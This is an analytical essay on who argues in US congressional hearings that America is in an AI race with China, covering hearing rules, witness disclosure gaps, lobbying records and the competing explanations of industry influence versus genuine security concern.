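# The AI race with China in congressional hearings: who makes the argument and what they stand to gain

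## How hearings work and what "the AI race" means

Congressional hearings are public sessions at which a committee of the US House of Representatives or Senate takes testimony from invited witnesses, usually to inform a bill, examine a government agency or draw attention to a subject. Many hearings since 2023 have dealt with artificial intelligence, and lawmakers of both parties, company executives, former officials and think-tank researchers have repeatedly claimed that the United States is in a race with China over AI and has to win it. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* reported that Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried at a January 2026 hearing that members "just keep saying it". Some of the people who make the claim work for firms that could gain or lose a lot of money from the laws under discussion. Public records partly show who is making the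 claim, what they want and what they would gain, but the records have gaps because of the way Congress runs hearings.

### Who gets to speak

The majority party chairs the committees, and the chair decides what a hearing is about. The majority therefore chooses the title, and AI titles can be loaded. The House Foreign Affairs Committee called a January 2026 hearing "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party", which presented AI as an arms race before any witness had testified. In the House, the chair must announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead, according to *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Witnesses testify only by invitation, or by subpoena if they are reluctant, and committee staff often interview candidates first, as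 the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) explains.

The minority party has less control over who testifies. House rules entitle its members to call witnesses on at least one day of any hearing if a majority of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes this "minority witness rule" as a fallback that members rarely use, because the majority normally agrees to invite someone the minority wants. The number of minority witnesses varies by committee. In a guide for members, House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) reported that some committees gave the minority a third of the witnesses and others gave it one per panel. The witness list for the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has five names: two company founders, the president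 of a technology-strategy group, a researcher from the free-market R Street Institute, and Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School, the only one labeled "Minority Witness".

Senate committees can allow the minority party more witnesses than House committees do. Under the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations Rules of Procedure* (2025), the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) may call as many non-governmental witnesses as the majority does. A tally of who testifies in the House reflects the chair's preferences at least as much as the balance of expert opinion.

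Each witness files a written statement, usually a day or more beforehand, and then summarises it aloud, by custom in about five minutes. House members get five minutes each for questions, and the parties normally take turns. Senate committees set their own limits, and several also allow five minutes. Staff often draft the questions, and senators often send more in writing afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes.

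Race language often enters hearings through members' questions. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a June 2025 hearing, Representative LaHood read out the hearing's subtitle, "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and turned to a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He asked Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, "does that inhibit us as it relates to winning this competition?" Mahnken had not mentioned state laws in his opening statement, and he replied that he would want to know more about the details. A count of race talk in that transcript would include this exchange, but the link between China and state law came from the congressman.

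### What the records hold and what they miss

Transcripts and written testimony are the fullest record. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days. House committees generally print their transcripts, though the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* notes that they are not required to. A reader needs the written statement as well as the transcript, because witnesses shorten their statements when they speak, and their detailed requests to Congress tend to be in the written version.

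Neither document shows how the panel came together, whom the committee passed over, or what a witness had already told members in private. Nobody has to publish a record of private meetings, but members occasionally mention them at hearings. At the June hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, about an experiment Clark had run on his own diary. Krishnamoorthi said he knew of it "because you told us in a previous meeting".

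The House's "Truth in Testimony" rule, clause 2(g)(5) of House Rule XI, requires witnesses to disclose certain financial interests. The current rule covers anyone who testifies in a non-governmental capacity. These witnesses must attach a curriculum vitae to their written statement and disclose any federal grants or contracts, and any contracts, grants or payments from a foreign government, that they received in the past 36 months and that relate to the subject of the hearing. They must give the amount and source of each, and include money received "by an entity represented by the witness". They must also state whether they are a fiduciary (such as a director, officer, adviser or resident agent) of any organisation with an interest in the subject. Committees publish these disclosures 24 hours before the testimony where practicable, and no later than one day after it.

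The New Republic dates the rule to 1997, when conservatives wanted to expose witnesses who depended on federal funds. The House added foreign money in 2015 and the fiduciary question in 2021, on a proposal by the California Democrat Katie Porter. The House-wide rule has never covered donations from private companies. A witness from a think tank whose largest donor is a chip maker can therefore testify at an AI hearing and fill in the form completely and honestly without naming the donor. This is a very large gap for a study of commercial interests. The House Armed Services Committee does ask about industry funding, so other committees could too.

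A second weakness is the phrase about representation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025) has boxes for "Self" and "Organization". A researcher who ticks "Self" represents no entity and so does not have to disclose the employer's grants and contracts. Only the fiduciary question still applies, because it concerns the person's own position, and an ordinary research fellow is seldom a fiduciary. Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* found that 90 of the 137 think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee since 2021 testified in a personal capacity. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for a more restrained foreign policy and disagrees with the think tanks in the count, but anyone can check the count against the forms. The magazine also found that enforcement is weak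 and that witnesses often leave the forms blank.

The Senate appears to have no equivalent. Shortly before the current Congress began in January 2025, Responsible Statecraft wrote that the Senate required no witness to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Nothing in the Congressional Research Service's account of Senate testimony, updated in May 2026, suggests a change, and the Foreign Relations Committee's 2025 rules for witnesses cover the length and filing of statements but not funding. So the executives who testified in *Senate Hearing 119-143*, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Brad Smith of Microsoft, had no such form to file. Their job titles made their interest obvious, but others had to look up the federal contracts behind it.

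Lobbying reports are the remaining source. They concern organisations and are not tied to any particular hearing. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file Form LD-2 every quarter. The form lists the client, the individual lobbyists, the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted, and the issues they lobbied on, with bill numbers as far as practicable. It also gives a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000, of a lobbying firm's income from the client or, for an organisation that lobbies for itself, its lobbying expenses.

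An LD-2 does not show which position the lobbyists took, so two companies on opposite sides of a chip bill can file nearly identical descriptions of their work. It also does not split the total among issues. A company that spent $1 million on tax, immigration and AI together reports $1 million and three issue codes. The form does not list the members and staff whom the lobbyists met. Nor does it include money the company gave to a think tank or spent on advertising to shape opinion, unless that money counts as support for lobbying contacts.

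### Three different races

Race framing means presenting AI policy as a contest with China that the United States must win. It covers at least three contests, and speakers shift between them, sometimes within a single statement. All of them came up at the June hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

In the race to AGI, the winner is the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and the prize is a lasting advantage over everybody else. Clark used this sense of the race in his opening statement when he said "America can win the race to build powerful AI". By powerful AI he meant something like "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he thought somebody could build by late 2026 or early 2027. He did not say in that statement how long the winner's advantage would last. In this sense of the race,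 what matters is the gap between the two countries when AGI arrives, so slowing China is worth as much as speeding up at home. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made this argument explicitly. Speaking of the two countries' relative velocity, he said the United States could accelerate, slow China down and "maintain that delta". This reasoning leads almost directly to export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell advanced chips to certain countries.

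The diffusion race is about whose chips, cloud services and models the rest of the world uses, so it is measured by market share and has no end date. Beall wanted the United States to "securely deploy the American AI stack globally", meaning the whole package from chips to software, before its allies had to choose an unfriendly alternative. On this view, refusing an export licence can mean losing a customer. Some people apply this reasoning to China itself and would rather have Chinese firms depend on American hardware than learn to do without it. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for information policy, told Roll Call that the choice between blocking China and making it dependent was a "tension" between rival theories.

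The military race is over which armed forces and intelligence services use AI better. Beall described a US military that could become "twice as lethal at half the cost". This race has no end point short of a war, or an enemy's decision not to start one. The policies that follow from it are contracts, quicker approvals and fewer barriers between soldiers and the technology. A country could have the best models in the world and still lose this race through slow procurement. Mahnken told the committee that American military culture tends to be averse to risk when it adopts new technology.

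Suppose an American firm wants to sell a slightly outdated AI chip to a Chinese cloud company. Someone who believes in the race to AGI would object that the sale gives China the one input it lacks. Someone who believes in the diffusion race would favor the sale because it keeps a customer away from Huawei. Under the military version, the answer depends on whether the People's Liberation Army can use the cloud company's computers. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked Clark a form of this question, and Clark answered that Washington should deny China any direct flow of computing power and insist on security safeguards at cloud companies elsewhere. That answer reconciles the aims for sales to third countries, but for sales to China it follows the race-to-AGI view.

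Beall complicated the scheme by arguing that the country is in two races. The first was for commercial dominance, which included economic, military and geopolitical advantage. The second was towards superintelligence, and he said of it, "This is humanity against time." He feared that people would lose control of very advanced systems whoever built them. He therefore asked for measures that fit poorly with the goal of beating China, including a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control and, if uncontrollable systems looked imminent, a narrow dialogue with Beijing.

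Arbel and Tokson (2026), both law professors, argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that none of these contests has a finish line. Their main point is that knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, four months later, partly because o1's release had shown that the approach worked. Arbel and Tokson say the only lasting military victory would be to disable the other side permanently, which is a war aim and should be debated as one. They see one possible route to a lasting lead, an AI system good enough to improve itself so that its advantage compounds. They doubt this would happen because returns usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck.

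The argument is stronger against some of the three versions of the race than others. The case for a race to AGI depends heavily on self-improvement, which is still an unsettled question. Against the diffusion race, Arbel and Tokson note that customers switch easily between models, which is a fair point about models but a weaker one about data centres full of one company's chips. They say any sustainable lead would be in chip design, advanced chipmaking, data centres and power, and they concede that some leads, in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted decades.

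### Claim, ask and stake

Speakers who bring up the race usually also ask for something. The claim is that the race exists and matters. The policy ask is the specific law, rule, subsidy or exemption the speaker wants. The commercial stake is the money the speaker's employer or funder would gain or lose if Congress granted the request. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, China may be a formidable rival even if a given subsidy is useless, and a firm may profit a lot from a good policy.

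Members of Congress use the AI race to argue for very different policies. In examples collected by Roll Call, Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, used it to argue for coal power, and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, invoked it while his committee took up a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, used it against the administration, in support of his bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the narrative "to unlock" other policies, from overriding state laws to faster construction, which should be judged on their own merits.

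Clark's testimony shows how a witness's claim, requests and stake can differ. His claim was about the race to AGI. He asked for stronger export controls on advanced semiconductors, federal capacity to test AI models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, especially in intelligence. Anthropic's stake differs with each request. It sells AI, so faster federal adoption means a bigger market for its products. Its stake in testing is harder to judge, because testing creates work for every developer but least for one that already tests a good deal.

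Anthropic's stake in export controls came out under questioning. Krishnamoorthi showed a chart of the chip maker Nvidia's revenue, which had kept rising after the controls began, and asked whether demand from companies like Anthropic explained it. Clark agreed: "We keep buying more compute than we have ever projected". A company with that much demand has reason to welcome a rule that stops Chinese buyers from bidding for the same chips, and further reason if the rule holds back Chinese developers who compete with it. How much Anthropic gains depends on whether it would otherwise have had to wait for the chips China cannot buy, which the exchange did not settle.

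The request may still be a good one. Mahnken and Beall, neither of whom works for an AI developer, also backed export controls, though Mahnken warned that the controls would not be enough on their own. Their support is stronger evidence than Clark's, and would be stronger still if we knew who funded their organisations.

The other two records add only a little in a case like this. As a witness for Anthropic, Clark would have to declare his position at the company and its federal contracts related to the hearing, but House rules do not require him to list its chip purchases, investors or customers. Anthropic's lobbying reports can show that it lobbied on export controls in a given quarter and its total lobbying spending, but readers need the transcript to learn which side it took.

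## The case that technology companies supply the argument

One explanation for the race talk in Congress is that technology companies put it there. On this view, executives and investors spread the idea through testimony, commission reports and newspaper advertisements, and tied their own requests to it, rather than just picking up an idea that was already popular in Washington. The central work is *When the Chips Are Down: Technology Actors as Power Brokers in the US-China "AI Race"* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, and three co-authors, Liu, Hashim and Snell. Liu retold its argument for general readers in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, an AI policy publication that Hashim edits.

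Liu's history compares, case by case, what prominent people in the industry said about China with what their companies wanted and, often, with the money they later made. Race framing took hold after 2017, supported limits on China's access to chips under President Biden, and has supported deregulation and exports since President Trump returned to office in 2025. Liu concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns" but says others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns.

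Ó hÉigeartaigh had made the charge more bluntly a year earlier. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he called the race for global dominance largely a fiction and wrote that many of its promoters "stand to benefit from it directly". He argued that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies. The history mainly shows who in America says China is racing, which is a separate question from whether it is.

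### From 2017 to 2024

In 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. According to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the plan called for China to be the world's "primary" leader in the technology by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells to the US military, and the think tank CSIS soon compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic.

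The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to match it. Transformer takes this from the New Yorker, which also reported that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is the most damaging case in the history, because the judgement comes from an official of the government that was being asked to pay. Altman also gave the warning outside any hearing, so it would not appear in a transcript.

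In 2018, senators called Mark Zuckerberg to testify after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He also said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Facebook used its users' data to target the advertising it sold, so a strict privacy law would have cost it money. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had been courting Beijing and had jogged around Tiananmen Square for the cameras. The hearing was not about China, so his testimony is a good example of a company invoking Chinese competition when its own conduct was under discussion.

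Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. But they also wrote that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", citing China's announced ambitions as an example. This is milder than calling the race largely a fiction, and it leaves room for companies to have exaggerated something real.

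The defence examples fit this case less well. Liu writes that defence companies followed Zuckerberg's lead, but the first example is a government official. Mark Esper, as defence secretary in 2019, urged technology companies to work with the military because of China's ambitions, so the argument came from the customer.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021, is open to a similar objection. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Transformer describes it as "stacked with industry insiders". The final report warned that the United States would probably lose its AI leadership to China within a decade if it did nothing. It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.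 Several of those recommendations would bring business to companies like the ones its members came from. Responsible Statecraft reports that in August 2023 Schmidt created White Stork, a start-up developing attack drones for Ukraine. But Congress had set up the commission by law, and members of Congress appointed most of the commissioners.

Alexandr Wang is the clearest case of a witness with a commercial interest in the argument. His company, Scale AI, prepared the data that developers use to train AI systems, and the Pentagon was a customer. Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, and that the country that moved new technology into warfare fastest would win. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "America Must Win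 the AI War".

Liu sets these statements alongside Pentagon contracts and budgets. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the military software company Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp used similar language, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Wang's testimony cannot have won Scale's deal, which came earlier, but the deal does show how much his company already depended on the customer whose budget he was discussing. The Pentagon might also have asked for more AI money in those years regardless of what executives said.

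The Biden years fit the company explanation least well. In October 2022 the administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Liu, citing Wired, traces the key work to a few officials whose careers overlapped at a Georgetown think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and in the White House science office. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives a similar account. Policymakers worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then focused on what China might do if it reached AGI first. American chip makers lost customers because of the controls, and Nvidia has called such controls "misguided".

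To account for these events, Liu broadens the group from companies to "tech leaders, investors and foundations". The most important foundation is Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It funded the Georgetown think tank and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and it paid for fellows who worked in congressional offices. Its influence is real and deserves scrutiny, but it is not a company protecting its revenue. Counting philanthropists who neither gain nor lose from a chip rule as "technology actors" makes the claim that technology actors spread the argument much easier to support.

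In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a long essay arguing that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and power. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. A Guardian report, *China bogeyman looms large over American firms' AI doomsday scenario* (2026), connects the essay to Congress. According to a summary of the report by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up Aschenbrenner's reasoning within months and recommended a funded programme in its annual report. The resemblance and timing are suggestive, but they don't show that the commission would have written something else without him.

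The most direct use of race framing against a safety provision came the same year. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

### How a rule becomes a gift to China

The history shows who used the argument, but explaining why it works so well on so many subjects requires a separate account.

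The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, described a loose alliance of industry and national-security figures who use the race to push back against regulation of Big Tech. They had used it to oppose antitrust and data privacy measures and, in industrial policy, to support more public money for large-scale AI. In a few years, the institute wrote, the race had gone from a "sporadic talking point" to an "increasingly institutionalized position", backed by joint initiatives of government, military and industry. In its later account of an "AI arms race 2.0", the institute put more weight on the public money. It argued that merging economic and security goals brings American AI firms patronage from their own government and perhaps from others. Race framing can therefore help companies resist regulation and win government support, and often one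 company wants both.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, calls the deregulatory half of this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term for the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve.

Suppose a senator proposes that developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Ordinarily, members would compare the cost of the tests with the harm they might prevent. Those who frame AI as a race instead count the cost in months of delay and assume that China will not impose the same delay on itself, so each month becomes a month given to China. The senator now has to show that the tests are worth losing the race for, and since losing is supposed to be a catastrophe, hardly any test can meet that standard. Because this argument doesn't depend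 on whether the tests are good, or on the content of any other rule, it works equally well in a merger case, a privacy bill or a copyright claim.

Abiri's version is useful because he doesn't dispute the race. He accepts that AI raises real security problems and asks whether deregulation would solve them. It would do so only if the lead it won lasted, rules slowed companies down appreciably, and the extra speed added more security than the missing safeguards took away. He denies all three. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. His evidence on the second is weaker. He argues that good rules often help innovation, but much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and a test for dangerous abilities may not affect an AI developer the way an emissions standard affects a car maker.

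Abiri also argues that the belief survives because it satisfies companies that want freedom from oversight, politicians who want a simple story, and a public ready to see competition everywhere. Companies are therefore only part of his explanation. Readers who check the employers of American witnesses should also know that Abiri teaches at Peking University, a Chinese state institution, although his argument rests on public sources.

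### The 2025 requests

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for public comments on an AI Action Plan, and companies responded with documents that contained both policy requests and talk of China. OpenAI's submission, dated March 13, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", the same year as the goal in the 2017 plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in it and found China invoked in every policy proposal, including faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. The Wire China reports that AI companies also used such language to seek an end to state regulation, and quotes OpenAI's warning that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". Google was more restrained, writing in the lines Abiri quotes of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will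 determine the outcome".

The count of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems because there is no baseline for how often other commenters, including those with nothing to sell, mentioned China. The administration was also working under an executive order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", so anyone hoping to persuade it had a reason to write about leadership.

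The argument's appearance in every proposal is better evidence, and the copyright proposal is the clearest example. Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over its use of their work, so the company would have wanted a favourable rule on training data even if China had no AI industry. Since OpenAI justified this request the same way as its requests on power plants and procurement, it was probably using the argument to sell its proposals. The argument could still be true, since a copyright ruling that stopped American training but not Chinese training would matter to a race. OpenAI had also used other patriotic themes. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the 2023–24 oversight hearings, describes Altman linking American values to AI development by talking about small business.

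### What the cases cannot show

The main weakness of the 2026 history is its selection of evidence. It gathers cases in which someone in or near the industry invoked China and stood to gain, but omits people who invoked China with nothing to gain and companies that got what they wanted without mentioning it. Without these comparisons, a reader can't tell whether a commercial stake makes race talk more likely or whether, by 2023, nearly everybody in Washington talked this way. Politicians certainly did. Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, 2026). Schumer, who was not selling AI, wanted more bipartisan work on it.

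The companies also disagree with one another, which makes the argument harder to trace to a single interest. In July 2026, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), executives from Anthropic and OpenAI were privately warning officials that Chinese firms were copying American models by training on their outputs. Amid talk of banning open models, which anyone can download, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then published a letter urging Washington not to restrict them. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. Both camps appealed to American leadership.

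I think the best point in favor of the company explanation is that the race language stayed the same while the policy reversed. Biden's officials used it to justify withholding chips from China, and Trump's use it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. The White House AI adviser David Sacks has argued that Chinese AI is better running on American chips than on Chinese ones. Phenomenal World (2025) ties the change to business, saying that American technology firms had reached the limits of what they could earn under hardware controls and were looking abroad. If the same language can justify opposite policies, something else must determine which one is chosen, and money is an obvious candidate. Beliefs about AGI are another. Transformer itself reports that several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and someone who doubts it has a sincere reason to care more about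 market share than about denying China compute.

The article appears to apply its standard less strictly to Anthropic. Liu calls its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a key player in pushing forward these ideas" and quotes his warning that China could surpass America "economically and militarily". But while the article links Palantir and Scale to contracts, Aschenbrenner to a fund and OpenAI to a wish list, it names no commercial gain for Anthropic and presents Amodei's argument as a matter of worldview. Yet the company's stake in export controls had already come up in Jack Clark's exchange with Krishnamoorthi in June 2025.

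The article also discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's primary funder and funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. According to the article, the foundation has close links with Anthropic, which its founder and former chief executive joined in 2025. Liu does name the foundation among those who shaped Biden's policy. Still, if a funder's interests are grounds for asking questions about a think-tank witness, they are also grounds for asking why the article leaves out Anthropic's interests.

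The AI Now Institute makes no such exception, saying that those most vocal about the existential risks of AGI have done as much to speed up the industry "as anything or anyone else". The Guardian report, as summarized by Guancha, takes a position between these views. It finds an economic motive behind the industry's fear of China and a long-standing hawkishness in Silicon Valley, and it names Amodei as the loudest voice.

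Liu argues in the article that the narrative misdescribes China and has consequences, whatever the motives behind it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that some promoters probably believe what they say and others may be inflating the threat, but that either way the lobbying resembles past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated a foreign danger. The comparison applies even to sincere promoters, because people tend to believe what suits them. Officials might be easy to persuade because, as Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) argues, private labs hold so much of the expertise and equipment that they shape what everyone else studies.

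Those who think companies supply the argument would probably answer the objection that politicians make it too by saying that many of the officials came from the industry. Transformer lists several in the Trump administration. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. The answer is fair for those officials but weak for Schumer and for the members of Congress who created Schmidt's commission. The cases are good evidence that companies amplify race framing and steer it towards their own requests, but much weaker evidence that they started it.

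Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That works only if lawmakers already respond to the word, so even this quote is evidence of a willing audience.

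## The case that the rivalry is real and Congress asks to hear about it

Companies that mention China may only be telling lawmakers what they already think. This second explanation fits Samm Sacks's "open secret" at least as well as the first. On this view, China is a capable rival, security officials reached that conclusion on their own, and committee chairs hold hearings to have it confirmed.

### What the chairs ask for

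Hearing titles are the easiest evidence to check, because the chair picks them before any witness speaks. At least four hearings in 2025 and 2026 had titles that took the contest for granted:

- May 2025, Senate Commerce Committee: "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation", at which Sam Altman, Lisa Su and Brad Smith testified
- June 2025, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party: "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead"
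- January 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee: "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party"
- April 2026, House Select Committee again: "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge"

Two of the four come from a committee that exists to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so they reveal little about Congress as a whole. Other chairs chose differently. A Senate Commerce subcommittee titled its September 2025 hearing "AI've Got a Plan" (transcript, Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Chuck Grassley, who chairs Senate Judiciary, planned a June 2026 hearing on social media and AI safety oversight whose title asked whether this was "Social Media's Big Tobacco Moment". Chairs write loaded titles to suit the direction they want a hearing to take, and on AI that direction has often been China.

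The chairmen's opening statements follow the titles of their hearings. Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce, opened the May 2025 hearing by presenting a race that America could win through innovation and lose by copying European regulation. Before any witness spoke at the April 2026 hearing, the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that "the pattern is clear" and that "China is willing to buy what they can, and steal what they cannot", according to Quaggin's *China willing to ‘buy’ or ‘steal’ US tech to get ahead*. The committee gave an investigation a similar title, "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". In it, the committee's staff wrote that "both governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026).

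The chairs also have reasons to worry about Chinese technology that did not come from AI companies. In November 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs House Homeland Security, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) begins with "The United States has seen this movie before" and then discusses Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the two firms' equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later spent billions of dollars removing it. That warning came five years before Altman told intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project, and it concerned telephone equipment, which no AI developer sells.

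The report's details are harder to separate from company interests. The chairmen found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had been making the same argument to officials in July. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that month that the American labs were "clearly worried" and would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw a competitive threat (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). But the headline of the announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), described China as trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models, which is more a politician's word than a lobbyist's. So the chairs may have supplied the suspicion and the companies some of the details.

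Congress also created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for national security, a mandate set out alongside the U.S.-China Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). A commission with that mandate will seldom report that there is nothing to worry about. Its chair, Randy Schriver, said in June 2026 that the AI competition "carries real stakes for our security and our economy" (U.S.-China Commission, *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack*, 2026). Its November report made 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The commissioners also concluded that China's military is trying to get Nvidia's best chips and that export controls are keeping it behind, according to Stan's *US report* (2026) in The Next Web. That conclusion is bad for Nvidia,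 one of the richest companies in America, which is evidence against the view that the commission takes direction from industry as a whole.

Industry witnesses do use the same language as the chairs. Flynn (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in June for a trade body of 80 technology companies, promised to "examine what is needed to ensure America wins the global AI race". This is close to the title of Cruz's hearing a year earlier. But one statement can't show who picked up the phrase from whom, since the same companies had been meeting members and their staff for years.

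### The Biden administration's reasons

The October 2022 chip controls are much better evidence that officials reached their view independently, because the officials acted against the largest American seller. For years the aim had been to keep China one or two generations behind in semiconductors, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*. Then two White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, told Alan Estevez, a recent arrival at the Commerce Department, that they were planning something big and would need his help, and six months later the government had a new strategy.

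Officials chose the timing of the controls for security reasons. According to The Wire China (2025), Nvidia was about to start full production of its H100, then its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it and while China still had trouble making its own semiconductors. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands, which they hoped would join the controls, were going slowly. In August 2022 the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and China responded with warships, missiles and almost two hundred aircraft. A former official recalled that the reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls. That month the administration privately informed Nvidia that two of its products now needed licences.

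By mid-2023 the administration was considering wider chip restrictions, which was bad news for Nvidia. Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) describes the restrictions as intended to keep Chinese AI firms "behind the curve." The concern went well beyond chips, and a Carnegie Endowment study (2026) describes how the administration set up a bureaucracy for competition with China, including the State Department's "China House" and parts of the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon.

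Open Philanthropy may have influenced these officials through the Georgetown think tank it funded, but it was not selling chips.

The same White House also issued an executive order asking developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with potential military uses. Biden's officials evidently saw no contradiction between competing with China and requesting these tests. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). His White House, which the same article says regards beating China as "an existential priority", has mostly been sceptical of regulation.

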